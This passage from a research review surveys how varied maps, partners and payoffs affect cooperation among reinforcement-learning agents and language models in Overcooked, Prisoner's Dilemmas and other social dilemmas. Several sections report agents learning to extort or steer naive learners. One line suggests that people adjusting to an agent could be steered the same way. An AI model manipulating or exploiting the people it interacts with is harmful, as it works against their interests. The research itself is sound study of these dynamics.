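Two layouts already had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play. Varied starts nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than doubled the cross-play scores in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Since Jha and colleagues' kitchens also differ only in their starting positions, CEC applies the same method much more broadly. Part of its success with new partners may therefore come from agents no longer freezing in unfamiliar situations, which requires no social norm.

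Even with varied starts, a gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring and 44 points in Counter Circuit. These are the two kitchens where cooks can circulate in either direction, so some of the remaining failures probably do come from cooks following conflicting conventions.

### Did every run learn the same convention?

High cross-play scores could also mean that all six CEC runs happened to learn the same arbitrary convention, such as always circling clockwise. The agents would then do well together and badly with anyone else. Jha and colleagues raised this objection and tested it by pairing agents trained with different methods. CEC agents worked with agents from other methods about as well as the population-trained agents did. This is evidence against a shared arbitrary convention, but it does not show that CEC agents are better than population-trained ones at working with other kinds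 of agents.

The researchers also treated the scores as payoffs in a larger game, in which each player chooses a training method instead of a move. In their simulation, methods that scored above average became more common, and the population moved towards CEC or its fine-tuned version. This is weaker evidence against the objection, because the payoffs include games between two agents trained by the same method. A method whose agents all shared a private convention could therefore also take over once it was common. CEC also had little competition on the 100 new kitchens, where FCP and E3T agents scored zero among themselves.

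The results with people are more convincing, because people had no chance to learn the agents' convention beforehand. In a follow-up study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a new set of agents with CEC and compared what they did in identical situations. In Coordination Ring, a cook holding an onion in the bottom left corner can go up and start a clockwise circuit, or go right and start a counterclockwise one. Some agents preferred to go up, and others preferred to go right.

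Training on many maps did not lead every run to the same convention, nor did it remove arbitrary conventions. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged over the five layouts, their CEC agents differed from one another about as much as the partners in an FCP population did, though they differed less in Coordination Ring. Different actions in the same situation can be harmless, but agents that circle a narrow ring in opposite directions get in each other's way. Like "always go to green", the rule "always go clockwise" works on every map where it applies.

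The same study also tested a simpler game, in which two players earn a reward only when both stay on the same one of two goals. CEC agents did well with new goal positions when their partners were familiar, but they scored lower with new partners. When both the partner and the goal positions were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with varied partners as well as varied maps.

### Varying maps and partners together

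Zhang and colleagues call the combined method Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first train several CEC agents separately and save early, middle and late versions of each. A new agent then trains with these frozen partners on varied maps, which amounts to maximising

J(π) = E[ S(π′, π, m) ], with π′ drawn from the saved partners P and m drawn from the mixture M,

where S is again the pair's total reward.

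The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game from its memory and its own action. To do this well, it has to anticipate what its partner will do. Cross-play scores fell noticeably when the researchers removed this prediction task.

In Overcooked, CECP beat CEC and several population methods in cross-play on the five original layouts, and it beat CEC on 100 new kitchens. In a study with 73 people, CECP earned more than every other method tested, and people found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The study did not include E3T, whose agents had previously earned the most with people, so it does not show whether CECP would beat them too.

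The CECP agents inferred how skilled their partner was and acted on that information. Zhang and colleagues could read the partner's stage of training from the network's memory, more accurately as the episode went on. They could not do this with a CEC agent. In one situation in Coordination Ring, a CECP agent holding an onion could put it in the nearest pot, which held one onion, or walk to a pot that held two. It used the nearest pot when its partner was well trained, leaving the partner to finish the soup, but tended to go to the fuller pot when its partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

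Adding partner variety does not always help. Jha and colleagues tried combining CEC with E3T, so that one partner took partly random actions in every kitchen. The cross-play score on the five original layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. On the 100 new kitchens, the combination scored 58.1, which was better than fine-tuned CEC but less than three soups' worth. They think the random actions added too much noise for a network of that size to learn from in the time available.

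### How far the result extends

Earlier work at DeepMind had measured the effect of map variety in four games. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels and tested them on 100 held-out levels. The games were a version of Overcooked, a traffic game, a team contest called Capture the Flag and a mixed-motive game called HarvestPatch. In all four, training on more levels improved performance on new levels, and the performance gap between training levels and new ones nearly vanished at about 1,000 training levels.

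In Overcooked, pairs of agents from different training runs also did better on new levels when either agent had trained on more levels. But on a level that all the agents had trained on, the best pairs had trained on 100 or 1,000 levels, and pairs trained on 10,000 did worse. This matches the fine-tuning experiment, where generality also reduced performance. McKee and colleagues tested partner variety separately by training populations of up to eight agents, or 16 in Capture the Flag, on a single level. Larger populations produced better agents in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, but made no detectable difference in the other two games.

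*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) reports less encouraging results. Agents trained on kitchens built from scratch, without the walls of the test layouts, and were then tested on the five original layouts. Those trained on random kitchens averaged 4.2 points with their best network. The most successful method used a second network that learned to design useful training kitchens, and its agents averaged 13.1 points, less than the score for one soup. Agents trained directly on the five layouts scored 217. With unfamiliar partners, the best of the generalising agents often did only slightly better than random play.

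Some of this failure comes from the training. About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible to solve, and the agents trained for about 400 million steps, compared with 3 billion for CEC. But Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them on 32 other layouts, most of them mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a simple square kitchen. The agents averaged 0.46 points, close to zero. Ruhdorfer and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. If it holds up, agents trained with CEC learn to handle new arrangements of objects within five familiar floor plans but fail when the walls change. Jha and colleagues could not have found this with their 100 new kitchens, because those came from the same generator as the training kitchens.

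That limit may not apply to map variety in general. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes agents trained on 6,000 generated layouts, in an order chosen to suit their progress. On five unseen layouts, they worked better with a program that imitates human players than agents trained by competing methods did. In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) create new partners during training by mixing the agent's own policy with random behaviour, and keep those that are neither too easy nor too hard to learn from. Their method can choose kitchens in the same way. The paper's conference version reports consistently strong results, including on the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge.

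### When nobody is tempted to defect

When both players in a cooking game receive the same reward, the best way to play is always an equilibrium. The agents can still settle on a worse equilibrium, or learn a different one from their partner's. Training on many kitchens can help with both problems, but because the reward is shared, it tests only how well agents can cooperate, not whether they would if their interests differed.

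Even keeping out of the partner's way doesn't show that an agent is willing to cooperate here, because a cook who steps aside and lets the partner deliver a soup gets the full 20 points. If only the cook who served a soup earned the points, a cook could score more by blocking the partner's path or taking a soup that the partner had cooked. An agent that is good at predicting its partner would be well equipped to do either.

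In McKee and colleagues' Capture the Flag experiments, training on more levels also made teams much better at beating opponents. On new levels, agents trained on a single level had a rating of 258 on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength, while agents trained on 10,000 levels reached 1,369.

HarvestPatch is the only one of the four games with a social dilemma. Six players collect apples, which grow back more slowly when fewer apples remain nearby. The group does best if everyone holds back, but each player gains in the short run by picking greedily. McKee and colleagues placed one agent among five from another training run and recorded what the single agent earned. It earned most when it had trained on one level and its companions on 10,000, and least when this was reversed, so the benefits of broad training went largely to the other players. The Prisoner's Dilemma has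 the same pattern, in which a lone defector earns the most and a lone cooperator the least. McKee and colleagues do not explain the result. Broadly trained agents may leave more apples for others, or narrowly trained ones may be greedier.

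## Reinforcement learning in games with a temptation to defect

When each player has its own reward, varied training has to teach agents both to work together and to turn down an immediate gain from defecting. Researchers have tried changing how much weight agents give to each other's rewards from one episode to the next, and changing whom the agents play.

### Drawing the agents' concern for each other at random

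Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, varied the payoffs by making agents share their rewards. At the start of each training episode, the computer draws a matrix T, and agent i then learns from the reward

r′_i = Σ_j T_ij · r_j

where r_j is what the original game pays agent j, and T_ij is the weight that agent i puts on it. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. To draw T, the program first splits the agents into groups at random. It then draws weights between 0 and 1 within each group, sets all the others to zero and rescales each agent's weights. An agent in a group of its own is purely selfish.

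Baker's simplest test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 2 and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator −2. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises its partner's by 4. An agent that puts weight w on its own reward and 1 − w on its partner's therefore loses 2w by cooperating and gains 4(1 − w), so it does better to cooperate, even in a single round, if w is below 2/3. With Baker's method of drawing the weights, w is below 2/3 for three-quarters of the agents that share a group with their partner. But the program puts the two agents in separate groups half the time, so half of the episodes are ordinary Prisoner's Dilemmas between selfish players.

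The agents do not see T exactly. Each gets its own noisy reading of every weight, including its own weights, along with how noisy each reading is. The noise levels are drawn separately for each agent, so one agent may know almost exactly how it and its partner are related while the partner knows almost nothing.

Baker expected this uncertainty to produce reciprocity. If a team earns a reward for finishing a task that only one member knows, the others do best to follow that member's lead. In the same way, an agent that cannot tell whether its partner is a friend or a foe should watch what the partner does and respond in kind. Once enough agents do this, even a selfish agent has a reason to cooperate, because if it defects, its partner will later stop cooperating.

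For the test, Baker made the agents purely selfish, removed the noise and let them observe both facts. Agents trained only as selfish players defected against each other. Agents trained with random concern cooperated with copies of themselves and defected more often against a program that always defects than against one that always cooperates.

The agents could see that both players were selfish, so this cooperation did not depend on uncertainty about which game they were in. Training episodes had a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and with these payoffs selfish players can sustain cooperation by reciprocity whenever that chance is above 50 per cent. The result therefore looks like equilibrium selection, in which training on the mixture led the agents to a good equilibrium that the selfish game already had. Baker did not report whether the cooperation survives further training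 on the selfish game alone. The test game was also not held out, because selfish episodes were common in training and only the complete absence of noise was unusual.

### What the uncertainty adds

Baker then changed what the agents knew about T during training.

| Readings of T in training | Against a copy | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Separate readings, separate noise levels | Cooperate | Defect in return |
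| Separate readings, same noise levels | Cooperate | Often keep cooperating |
| Same readings, same noise levels | Defect | Defect |

When both agents had the same information, neither could learn anything about T from the other's moves, and they settled on constant defection. The payoffs varied as much as before, so varying the payoffs was not enough alone to produce cooperation.

Another comparison varied how evenly group members shared their rewards. When members shared almost equally and saw T without noise, reciprocity never appeared. The theory of recognisable games predicts this, because the agents face two clearly different games, one in which their interests coincide and one in which both are selfish, and can learn a separate rule for each.

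However, reciprocity apparently also developed with unequal weights and no noise, though more slowly and less stably, so private information cannot be the whole explanation. Another factor may be that the weights vary continuously and hardly ever repeat, which forces the network to treat similar relationships alike. Cooperation could then spread from episodes in which it directly benefits the agent to similar ones in which it depends on reciprocity, much as investing spreads between similar games in Steiner and Stewart's model.

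In training, the agents also met unfamiliar partners, because each agent had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by an earlier version of itself. Baker found that this made reciprocity far more stable.

### Reputations and coalitions

Baker also tested whether agents would reciprocate on behalf of others. In each round, two of three agents, drawn at random, played the Prisoner's Dilemma while the third watched. In the test, one agent watched every round but the last, then played against an agent that had either always cooperated or always defected. Agents trained with uncertainty usually defected against the defector and cooperated with the cooperator. Selfish agents did not learn to do this, and neither did agents trained with random concern but no uncertainty.

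Agents found it harder to keep track of reputations over many rounds. In some runs, they cooperated up to 60 per cent more with a partner they had got on with earlier than with a constant defector. But they were far from consistent, and they needed to train with many earlier versions of themselves. Baker later tried negative weights, which make an agent gain from another's losses, and found that reputations emerged much more stably, though the paper gives no figures.

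In Prisoner's Buddy, a five-player game, each agent chooses another agent or sits out. If two agents choose each other, each gets 2. If an agent's choice is not returned, it loses 2 and the agent it chose gets 1. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing, while agents trained with random concern formed pairs that often lasted most of the episode.

Oasis is a simulated physical world with three agents and enough food for two. The agents can attack each other, and an agent that runs out of health is out of play for 100 steps. Agents trained with random concern earned more and died less often than selfish ones. But when uncertainty in training was high, one agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode, because the other two had teamed up and mostly kept it away from the food. Judged by average reward, this counts as successful cooperation, even though it harms one agent.

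Baker also used two larger social dilemmas, Harvest and Cleanup. Harvest poses the same problem of overpicking as HarvestPatch. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. Random concern raised the group's total reward to about the level of earlier methods, and uncertainty made no important difference. Baker measured only total reward in these games, so the agents may have learned to share the work without learning to resist a free-rider.

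### Changing the partner and keeping the game

Weis and colleagues trained agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents cooperated only when they trained with both other learners and simple players with random strategies, and had to work out which kind they faced. Because the experiment used only one game, it is evidence about partner diversity and not about mixtures of games.

Each game lasted 100 rounds. In each round, both players scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator −1. The researchers gave each simple player five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over a long game, always cooperating scores more than always defecting against only about 7 per cent of such players. Playing them therefore mostly rewards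 defection, but it also rewards quickly finding out how a partner responds.

Weis and colleagues studied how cooperation develops by building it up in stages. They first trained an agent only against simple players. The agent learned to recognise its partner's strategy from the partner's moves and to switch to a good reply within the episode, without any change to the network's weights.

They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, making cooperation just worthwhile for the frozen agent while keeping most of the benefit. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. A simple one for these payoffs is to cooperate with probability 5/7 after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 and then gains 2 with probability 5/7, or about 1.43 on average. The partner's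 best reply is to cooperate in every round, which earns it 3/7 per round, while the extortioner earns 9/7.

The frozen agent could be extorted because it adapted, unlike a partner that always defects, which does not respond to incentives. With one of the two learning algorithms tested, the new agent earned about 1.25 against the frozen agent, more than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation; with the other, it earned about 0.9.

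Finally, the researchers trained two extortioners against each other. If both players used a fixed 5/7 strategy, cooperation would gradually die out. But each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, since one more cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 1 and then raises it by 1.43 on average in the next round. Learning therefore pushes both to cooperate more often. In the experiment, cooperation rose both within episodes and over the course of training.

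Training with both kinds of partner maintains all these pressures at once. The simple players keep the agents adaptable, and the learners can exploit that adaptability in each other. Each of the two changes that led to mutual defection removed part of this process. Without simple players, the agents had no reason to learn to adapt. When the researchers revealed the partner's identity at the start, the agents could use a separate rule for other learners, and that rule did not need to be adaptive.

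The cooperation was not always stable. With advantage actor-critic, the more standard of the two algorithms, some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation but later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

### Agents that take their partner's learning into account

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) proposed the explanation based on extortion in *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*. They distinguished naive learners, which treat their partner as fixed, from learning-aware agents, which remember several consecutive episodes and can therefore see how their behaviour changes what the partner learns. Learning-aware agents extorted naive learners, and two extortioners then learned to cooperate with each other. In a group containing only learning-aware agents, the agents kept defecting against each other.

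Meulemans and colleagues found that constant mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium in a group that mixes learning-aware agents with naive learners, because a learning-aware agent can gain by giving up constant defection and steering the naive learners into cooperating. The mixture also helps learners find a good equilibrium.

The same account explains the behavior of an older method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent simulates how its partner would learn from the current game and adjusts its policy accordingly. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperate if they simulate only a few learning steps. If they simulate many, each tries to extort the other as if it were a naive learner, and both end up with low rewards.

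They also trained agents on a two-player version of Cleanup, in which players can briefly freeze each other. When paired with each other, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly and attacked less than agents trained with earlier methods. They also steered naive learners into attacking less often and doing most of the cleaning. A designer who wants agents that treat everyone well should therefore test them with weaker partners as well as with equals. People who gradually adjust to an agent might be steered in the same way.

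The group may be able to supply the variety itself. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), learners choose among strategies that depend only on the partner's last move, starting from a uniformly random mix. The population moves first to constant defection, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous form of tit-for-tat that sometimes forgives a defection. After that it cycles among several strategies while cooperation stays nearly complete. These learners have an easier task than most because each strategy's reward is its long-run expected payoff against the current population.

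### Would either kind of variety be enough alone?

A player who doesn't know its partner's payoffs is in much the same position as one who doesn't know its partner's strategy. Baker cites a 1982 analysis by David Kreps and colleagues of a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, where ordinary theory predicts constant defection. They showed that rational players will often cooperate if they think the partner might be playing tit-for-tat or might prefer cooperation. In both cases, a player has to judge the partner by its moves, and a selfish player has a reason to behave like a cooperative one.

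Varied partners were enough to produce Weis and colleagues' result, since the game never changed. It is less clear what was needed for Baker's result, because agents with different weights behave differently, so changing the payoffs also changed the partners. Earlier versions of the agents added more variety.

To separate the effect of varied payoffs from that of varied partners, a researcher could save the partners from a finished run of Baker's method and train a new agent with them on the selfish game only. If the new agent learned to reciprocate, varied payoffs would have mattered mainly as a way of producing varied partners. This result seems likely, because Baker notes that a learner trained against constant defectors half the time and tit-for-tat players the other half will follow its partner's lead. Random payoffs would still be useful to a designer, because in a complex game redrawing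 a table of weights is much easier than writing a varied set of partners by hand.

The opposite experiment, which varies the payoffs but not the partners, is hard to run in self-play because the partner learns from the same changing payoffs. Baker's experiment in which agents had identical readings of T comes closest, and those agents defected.

### Concern for the group that never varies

Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, is a useful comparison with Baker's method because its original version varied the partners at test time but kept the training game fixed. Leibo and colleagues trained separate agents for each of its 21 games, since what an agent can see and do differs between games. For each of three learning algorithms, they trained one set of agents on their individual rewards and, except in purely competitive games, another on the average reward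 of all players.

In a Stag Hunt, two of the three algorithms scored about as well in training with the shared reward as with individual rewards. But with unfamiliar partners, the agents trained on the shared reward scored closer to random play. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. The main exception was Clean Up, the suite's version of the river game, where only agents trained on the shared reward did significantly better than random.

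The agents trained on the shared reward left the unfamiliar players better off on average, so whether these agents did worse depends on whose rewards are counted. But if agents must also protect themselves, these results favour Baker's random concern over full concern in every episode. Baker likewise argues that an agent that has only seen cooperation has had no practice in dealing with a defector, and that nobody can predict how it will respond to one.

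### One agent trained on a vast range of games

DeepMind's XLand comes closer to a true mixture of games. It generates three-dimensional worlds and gives each player a goal, such as holding a certain object or keeping the other player in view. The players' goals may agree, conflict or have little to do with each other. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes training a single agent across this whole space. The researchers then took 13 copies of the agent from different points in training and paired them in games they had designed by hand, including a version of Chicken with these payoffs:

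| Chicken in XLand | Cooperate | Dominate |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Dominate** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

As training went on, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself. It also became more likely to dominate copies saved very early in training. The researchers suggest that cooperation needs two capable players, so a weak partner may be harder to cooperate with.

In another test, an agent could complete its goal with either of two equally distant spheres, one of which the other player needed. Later copies more often took the sphere the other player did not need, although this did not necessarily earn them more. These copies had never trained against each other, so the behaviour must have developed in other games or with other partners.

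This is some of the best evidence that social behaviour can carry over to a new game, but it does not show that the range of games was responsible. The later copies had trained on more games but also for longer, and the researchers did not compare them with an agent trained for the same time on a few games. The payoffs also make cooperation hard to interpret. A pair earns 3 in total when one player dominates and the other gives way, but only 2 when both cooperate. Two copies that cooperate avoid the worst outcome, but they would earn more by taking turns to dominate.

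### When variation within a game makes cooperation harder

Variation can also push learners towards a worse equilibrium. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, placed a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents that reached the stag together got 25 each, an agent that reached it alone lost 1, and an agent that picked a plant got 2. The game had eight versions, which differed in whether the agents' starting squares, the stag's starting square and the stag's movements were random or followed a fixed rule.

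Random starting squares did little to reduce cooperation. But when the stag moved at random, the agents ended up picking plants almost exclusively in three of four versions of the game. In the other five of the eight versions, they learned to hunt together much of the time. Agents that had settled on picking plants did not learn to cooperate even with twelve times as much training.

Yasir and colleagues describe picking plants as the less risky equilibrium, but the agents more likely picked plants because they lacked the skill to hunt. Agents early in training rarely catch a randomly moving stag at the same moment, whereas a plant stays still and gives a small reward at once. Fear of a partner who will not hunt is an unlikely explanation, because with these payoffs hunting is worthwhile if the partner's chance of hunting is above 3/26, or about 12 per cent.

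The researchers solved the problem by first training agents in a different version of the game, where plants were worth nothing and agents lost half a point with every step. When the original payoffs were restored, the agents kept hunting and earned far more than they could from plants. When two such agents later played together, they averaged between about 8 and 15 points each, depending on the version, compared with about 2 for a pair of plant pickers. This shows directly that reinforcement learners can carry a good equilibrium from one game to another. However, mutual hunting was already an equilibrium of the original game, and the experiment does not show what would happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

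### Dilemmas held out of training

The most direct test would be to train one agent on several social dilemmas and then give it a dilemma with new payoffs. Few studies seem to have done this with agents that learn from scratch. McKee and colleagues varied the levels of HarvestPatch but kept its rules the same. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenSocialJax* that existing suites of social dilemmas were not designed to vary a game's hidden rules. Their suite has tens of millions of rule sets for Clean Up and Harvest, but they used it to test language models and did not train agents on it. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether training carries over to held-out games and new opponents, again with language models.

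*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent experiment with small networks, but it trained on only one dilemma. It trained a learning rule instead of a finished strategy. After every match of 20 rounds, the rule uses the agent's own payoff table and experience to adjust the agent's chances of cooperating. The agent starts each series of matches with a random strategy, so whatever it learns comes from the rule.

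Lee and colleagues trained agents using the rule on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with partners that included copies of themselves, naive learners and fixed strategies. Two agents using the rule cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds. An agent paired with a naive learner steered it into cooperating 93 per cent of the time by the end, while cooperating only 16 per cent of the time itself. Meulemans and colleagues found the same combination of cooperation with equals and extortion of naive learners.

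The researchers then used the rule, without further training, in Chicken and a Stag Hunt. In Chicken, it had the best results of any method in the tournament when it played a copy of itself. It came third against other methods. In a tournament without the strongest exploiter, it averaged 1.81 per round, compared with 2.11 for a rule trained on Chicken.

In the Stag Hunt, the rule came fifth in its tournament, although it earned more than its opponent in every pairing. A player can outscore its partner in that game only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, which earns it 3 instead of the 4 each would get if both hunted stag. A rule trained on the Stag Hunt itself scored 0.25 more per round. Taking advantage of the partner had earned high rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the rule kept doing it in the Stag Hunt, where it lowered the agent's own reward. Lee and colleagues suggest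 training one rule across several games as a next step.

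## Language models trained or prompted with several games

Unlike an agent that learns from scratch, a language model starts its first game with tendencies from its training text, which includes material about the Prisoner's Dilemma, and from later training as an assistant. Experience in one game can then affect its play in another in two ways. Researchers can train the model further, which changes its weights, or they can add a lesson from earlier games to the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Adding a lesson doesn't change the weights, so it affects the model's play only while it remains in the prompt.

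### Training on one dilemma, testing on others

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b, a small open Google model, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the opening tables. Each prompt contained the payoff table and both players' last moves but did not name the game, and the model had to choose "action1" or "action2". The researchers trained separate copies with different rewards, with five training runs per reward. The table shows what the copies learned with tit-for-tat as the partner.

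| Reward for each answer | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Own points | Defect |
| −3 for defecting after the partner cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never defect against a cooperator |
| Both players' points added together | Cooperate |
| Own points, minus 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated | Cooperate and defect about equally often, but avoid defecting against a cooperator |

Constant defection is a poor reply to tit-for-tat in a long game, since it soon earns 1 point a round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. The selfish model probably learned to defect constantly because training rewarded each answer only with the points from its own round, so nothing linked a defection to the partner's retaliation.

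Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four new games: a Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky (two people want to meet but prefer different concerts), and a coordination game in which the best joint result requires defection. The partner moved at random, and the actions had new names, "action3" and "action4". The model trained not to betray cooperators kept to that rule in every game. It mostly defected after its partner defected and almost never after its partner cooperated. The model trained on the joint total cooperated nearly always, even in the game where cooperating lowered the total. It had learned to cooperate, which raises the total in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but had not learned to pursue the highest total in other games.

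Even the more successful rule may be narrower than it looks. The cooperative action had the lower number in both training and testing, so a model that had only learned to answer cooperators with the lower number would have passed. The models' behaviour changed when the researchers reused the training labels with their meanings swapped. Camerer and Knez saw a similar dependence on labels in people, whose habit of choosing 7 largely disappeared when the strategies had different numbers. The language models also tended to repeat their trained pattern when a prompt had no payoff table, especially if it mentioned a game or another agent's last move. *MoralReason* (2025) also argues that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that the model generalises.

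*You Only Align Once* (2026) tests models in a setting that differs more from their training. It places Qwen3-14B models trained only on the Red-Black Game, an exercise based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. A second population of 100 agents has the original weights, and both populations get the same prompt, which pushes them to exploit others. Comparing the two separates the effect of training from the model's original behaviour. The paper also reports that adding one trained Qwen agent raised cooperation among untrained Llama models from 65 to 92 per cent. A group's cooperation can therefore rise because of a few influential partners, even if most of the agents have learned nothing new.

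Both experiments trained on a single game, so neither can show whether a mixture would have carried over further.

### Rewards for greed, reciprocity and equilibrium play

Training can also remove a language model's initial cooperative habits. In experiments by Piche and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen, Llama and Gemma models play greedily in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games. In the coin game, the models truthfully told each other who valued the coins more and then each claimed all the coins.

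Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each move. The usual weight is the move's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than average. Advantage Alignment uses

A_t + βγ · B_t · Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A_k

where A_t and B_t are the agent's and the partner's advantages in round t, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has done well in recent rounds, the sum is positive, and training favours moves that help the partner. If the agent has done badly, the sum is negative, and training favours moves that hurt the partner.

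In a game of dividing hats, books and balls, pairs of players trained this way averaged 109.8 points each, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. Against a greedy opponent, the trained players earned 82.0 points and the opponent earned 86.5, so the opponent gained little by exploiting them. The trained players took advantage of players who always cooperated, earning 134 points while the cooperators earned 102.7. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the same training method failed on Olmo3, another open model, whose answers became garbled.

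The model sometimes played against older versions of itself, which gave it some diversity of partners. Without these partners, scores in the dividing game fell to 82.7, roughly the greedy level. With them but without the added term, every run still became greedy. Weis and colleagues' small sequence models, by contrast, learned to cooperate from varied partners alone. Older copies of a model that is growing greedier are probably a much narrower set of partners than players with random strategies. All of the held-out tests used new opponents in games that the models had trained on, so they did not test carry-over between games.

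Better strategic play can also mean less cooperation. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, trained Gemma 3 12B to reach equilibria in five classic games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes (also called Bach or Stravinsky) and Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The model gained a point for each correct answer to questions about the game, such as what payoff the other player would receive, and lost a point for each wrong one. An untrained copy of the model also scored its play, and the trained model learned to prefer outcomes that matched the target equilibrium.

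Before training, pairs of models rarely reached an equilibrium in which each player makes a definite choice. After training, they reached one much more often, although in Chicken this required another model that could add instructions to their prompts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the target was mutual defection, so success meant that the models cooperated less.

The training batches mixed the different kinds of feedback, but Huh and Mohapatra do not say whether one model trained on all five games. When players could exchange messages first, the trained models also reached the targets with new partners, including untrained models and models from other training runs, though the games stayed the same. In another experiment, they trained only one of the players in Matching Pennies to maximise its own payoff, and it learned to beat an untrained opponent by a wide margin. Such competitive training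 might make a model less cooperative elsewhere. Researchers could test this directly by having the same model play a Stag Hunt before and after the training.

### Lessons in the prompt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested whether lessons from simple games would help language models in a harder one, without changing the models' weights. Groups of four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) played ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60 per cent and was split equally among the players, so each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 1.6 to the group in total. Players could then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent took 3 from the target.

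Each player ends with 200 tokens if nobody contributes or punishes, and with 320 if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes. The players knew which round was the last, so standard theory predicts that each ends with 200.

Some groups played simpler games first. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record of play and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which the researchers put at the start of the prompts for later games. They ran 30 trials of each of the four main conditions but lost one trial of the full sequence. The last row of the table shows a follow-up test.

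| Before the final game | Average tokens per player |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 211.7 |
| A short public goods game without punishment | 199.0 |
| Simpler games in random order | 182.0 |
| Full sequence: two-player dilemma, four-player dilemma, short public goods game | 153.6 |
| Full sequence with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The short public goods game made no clear difference, as results varied so much between trials that the 13-token gap could easily be chance. The full sequence reduced payoffs by 27 per cent, far more than chance would explain, and left players with less than the 200 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. They must therefore have lost at least 46 tokens each through punishing others and being punished. So the lessons did not simply teach the players to follow standard theory, which predicts no punishment either.

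The first two games in the full sequence were three-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, one with two players and one with four. In one trial, the players in both games cooperated until the last round. After the two-player game, Claude advised either cooperating unconditionally or defecting from the first round. After the four-player game, it described defection from the first round as the dominant strategy. After the public goods game, its lesson was that immediate defection is best when there is no punishment or communication. The final game allowed punishment, but one DeepSeek player cited the earlier lessons as its reason for defecting at once. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism and found it in 62 per cent of the reasoning they classified from the full sequence.

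The follow-up test replaced the lessons with generic advice such as "Consider your options carefully". The average payoff rose to 251.1, and learned pessimism fell to under 5 per cent of the reasoning, so the content of the lessons had caused the damage. But the prompts seem to have carried nothing else from one game to the next, so players with neutral lessons began the final game with no information about the earlier ones. The comparison therefore does not show whether playing several games would change a model that remembered them or trained on them.

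By the same reasoning, groups with neutral lessons should have played like groups with no earlier games, yet they earned 39 tokens more. A reminder to think carefully may help. In a separate experiment on what looks like the same game, groups without lessons averaged only 184.4 tokens, so scores may also vary between batches of trials. The reported cooperation rates do not explain the difference. They are zero for both versions of the full sequence, although players could average 251.1 tokens only by contributing at least 43 per cent of their tokens.

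The effect of game order is also unclear. Groups that played the full sequence earned 28 fewer tokens than groups that played the games in random order. But in one of the random-order trials, the final game came third, so those players had received only two lessons instead of three. If this was common, part of the gap may exist because the random-order groups received less bad advice.

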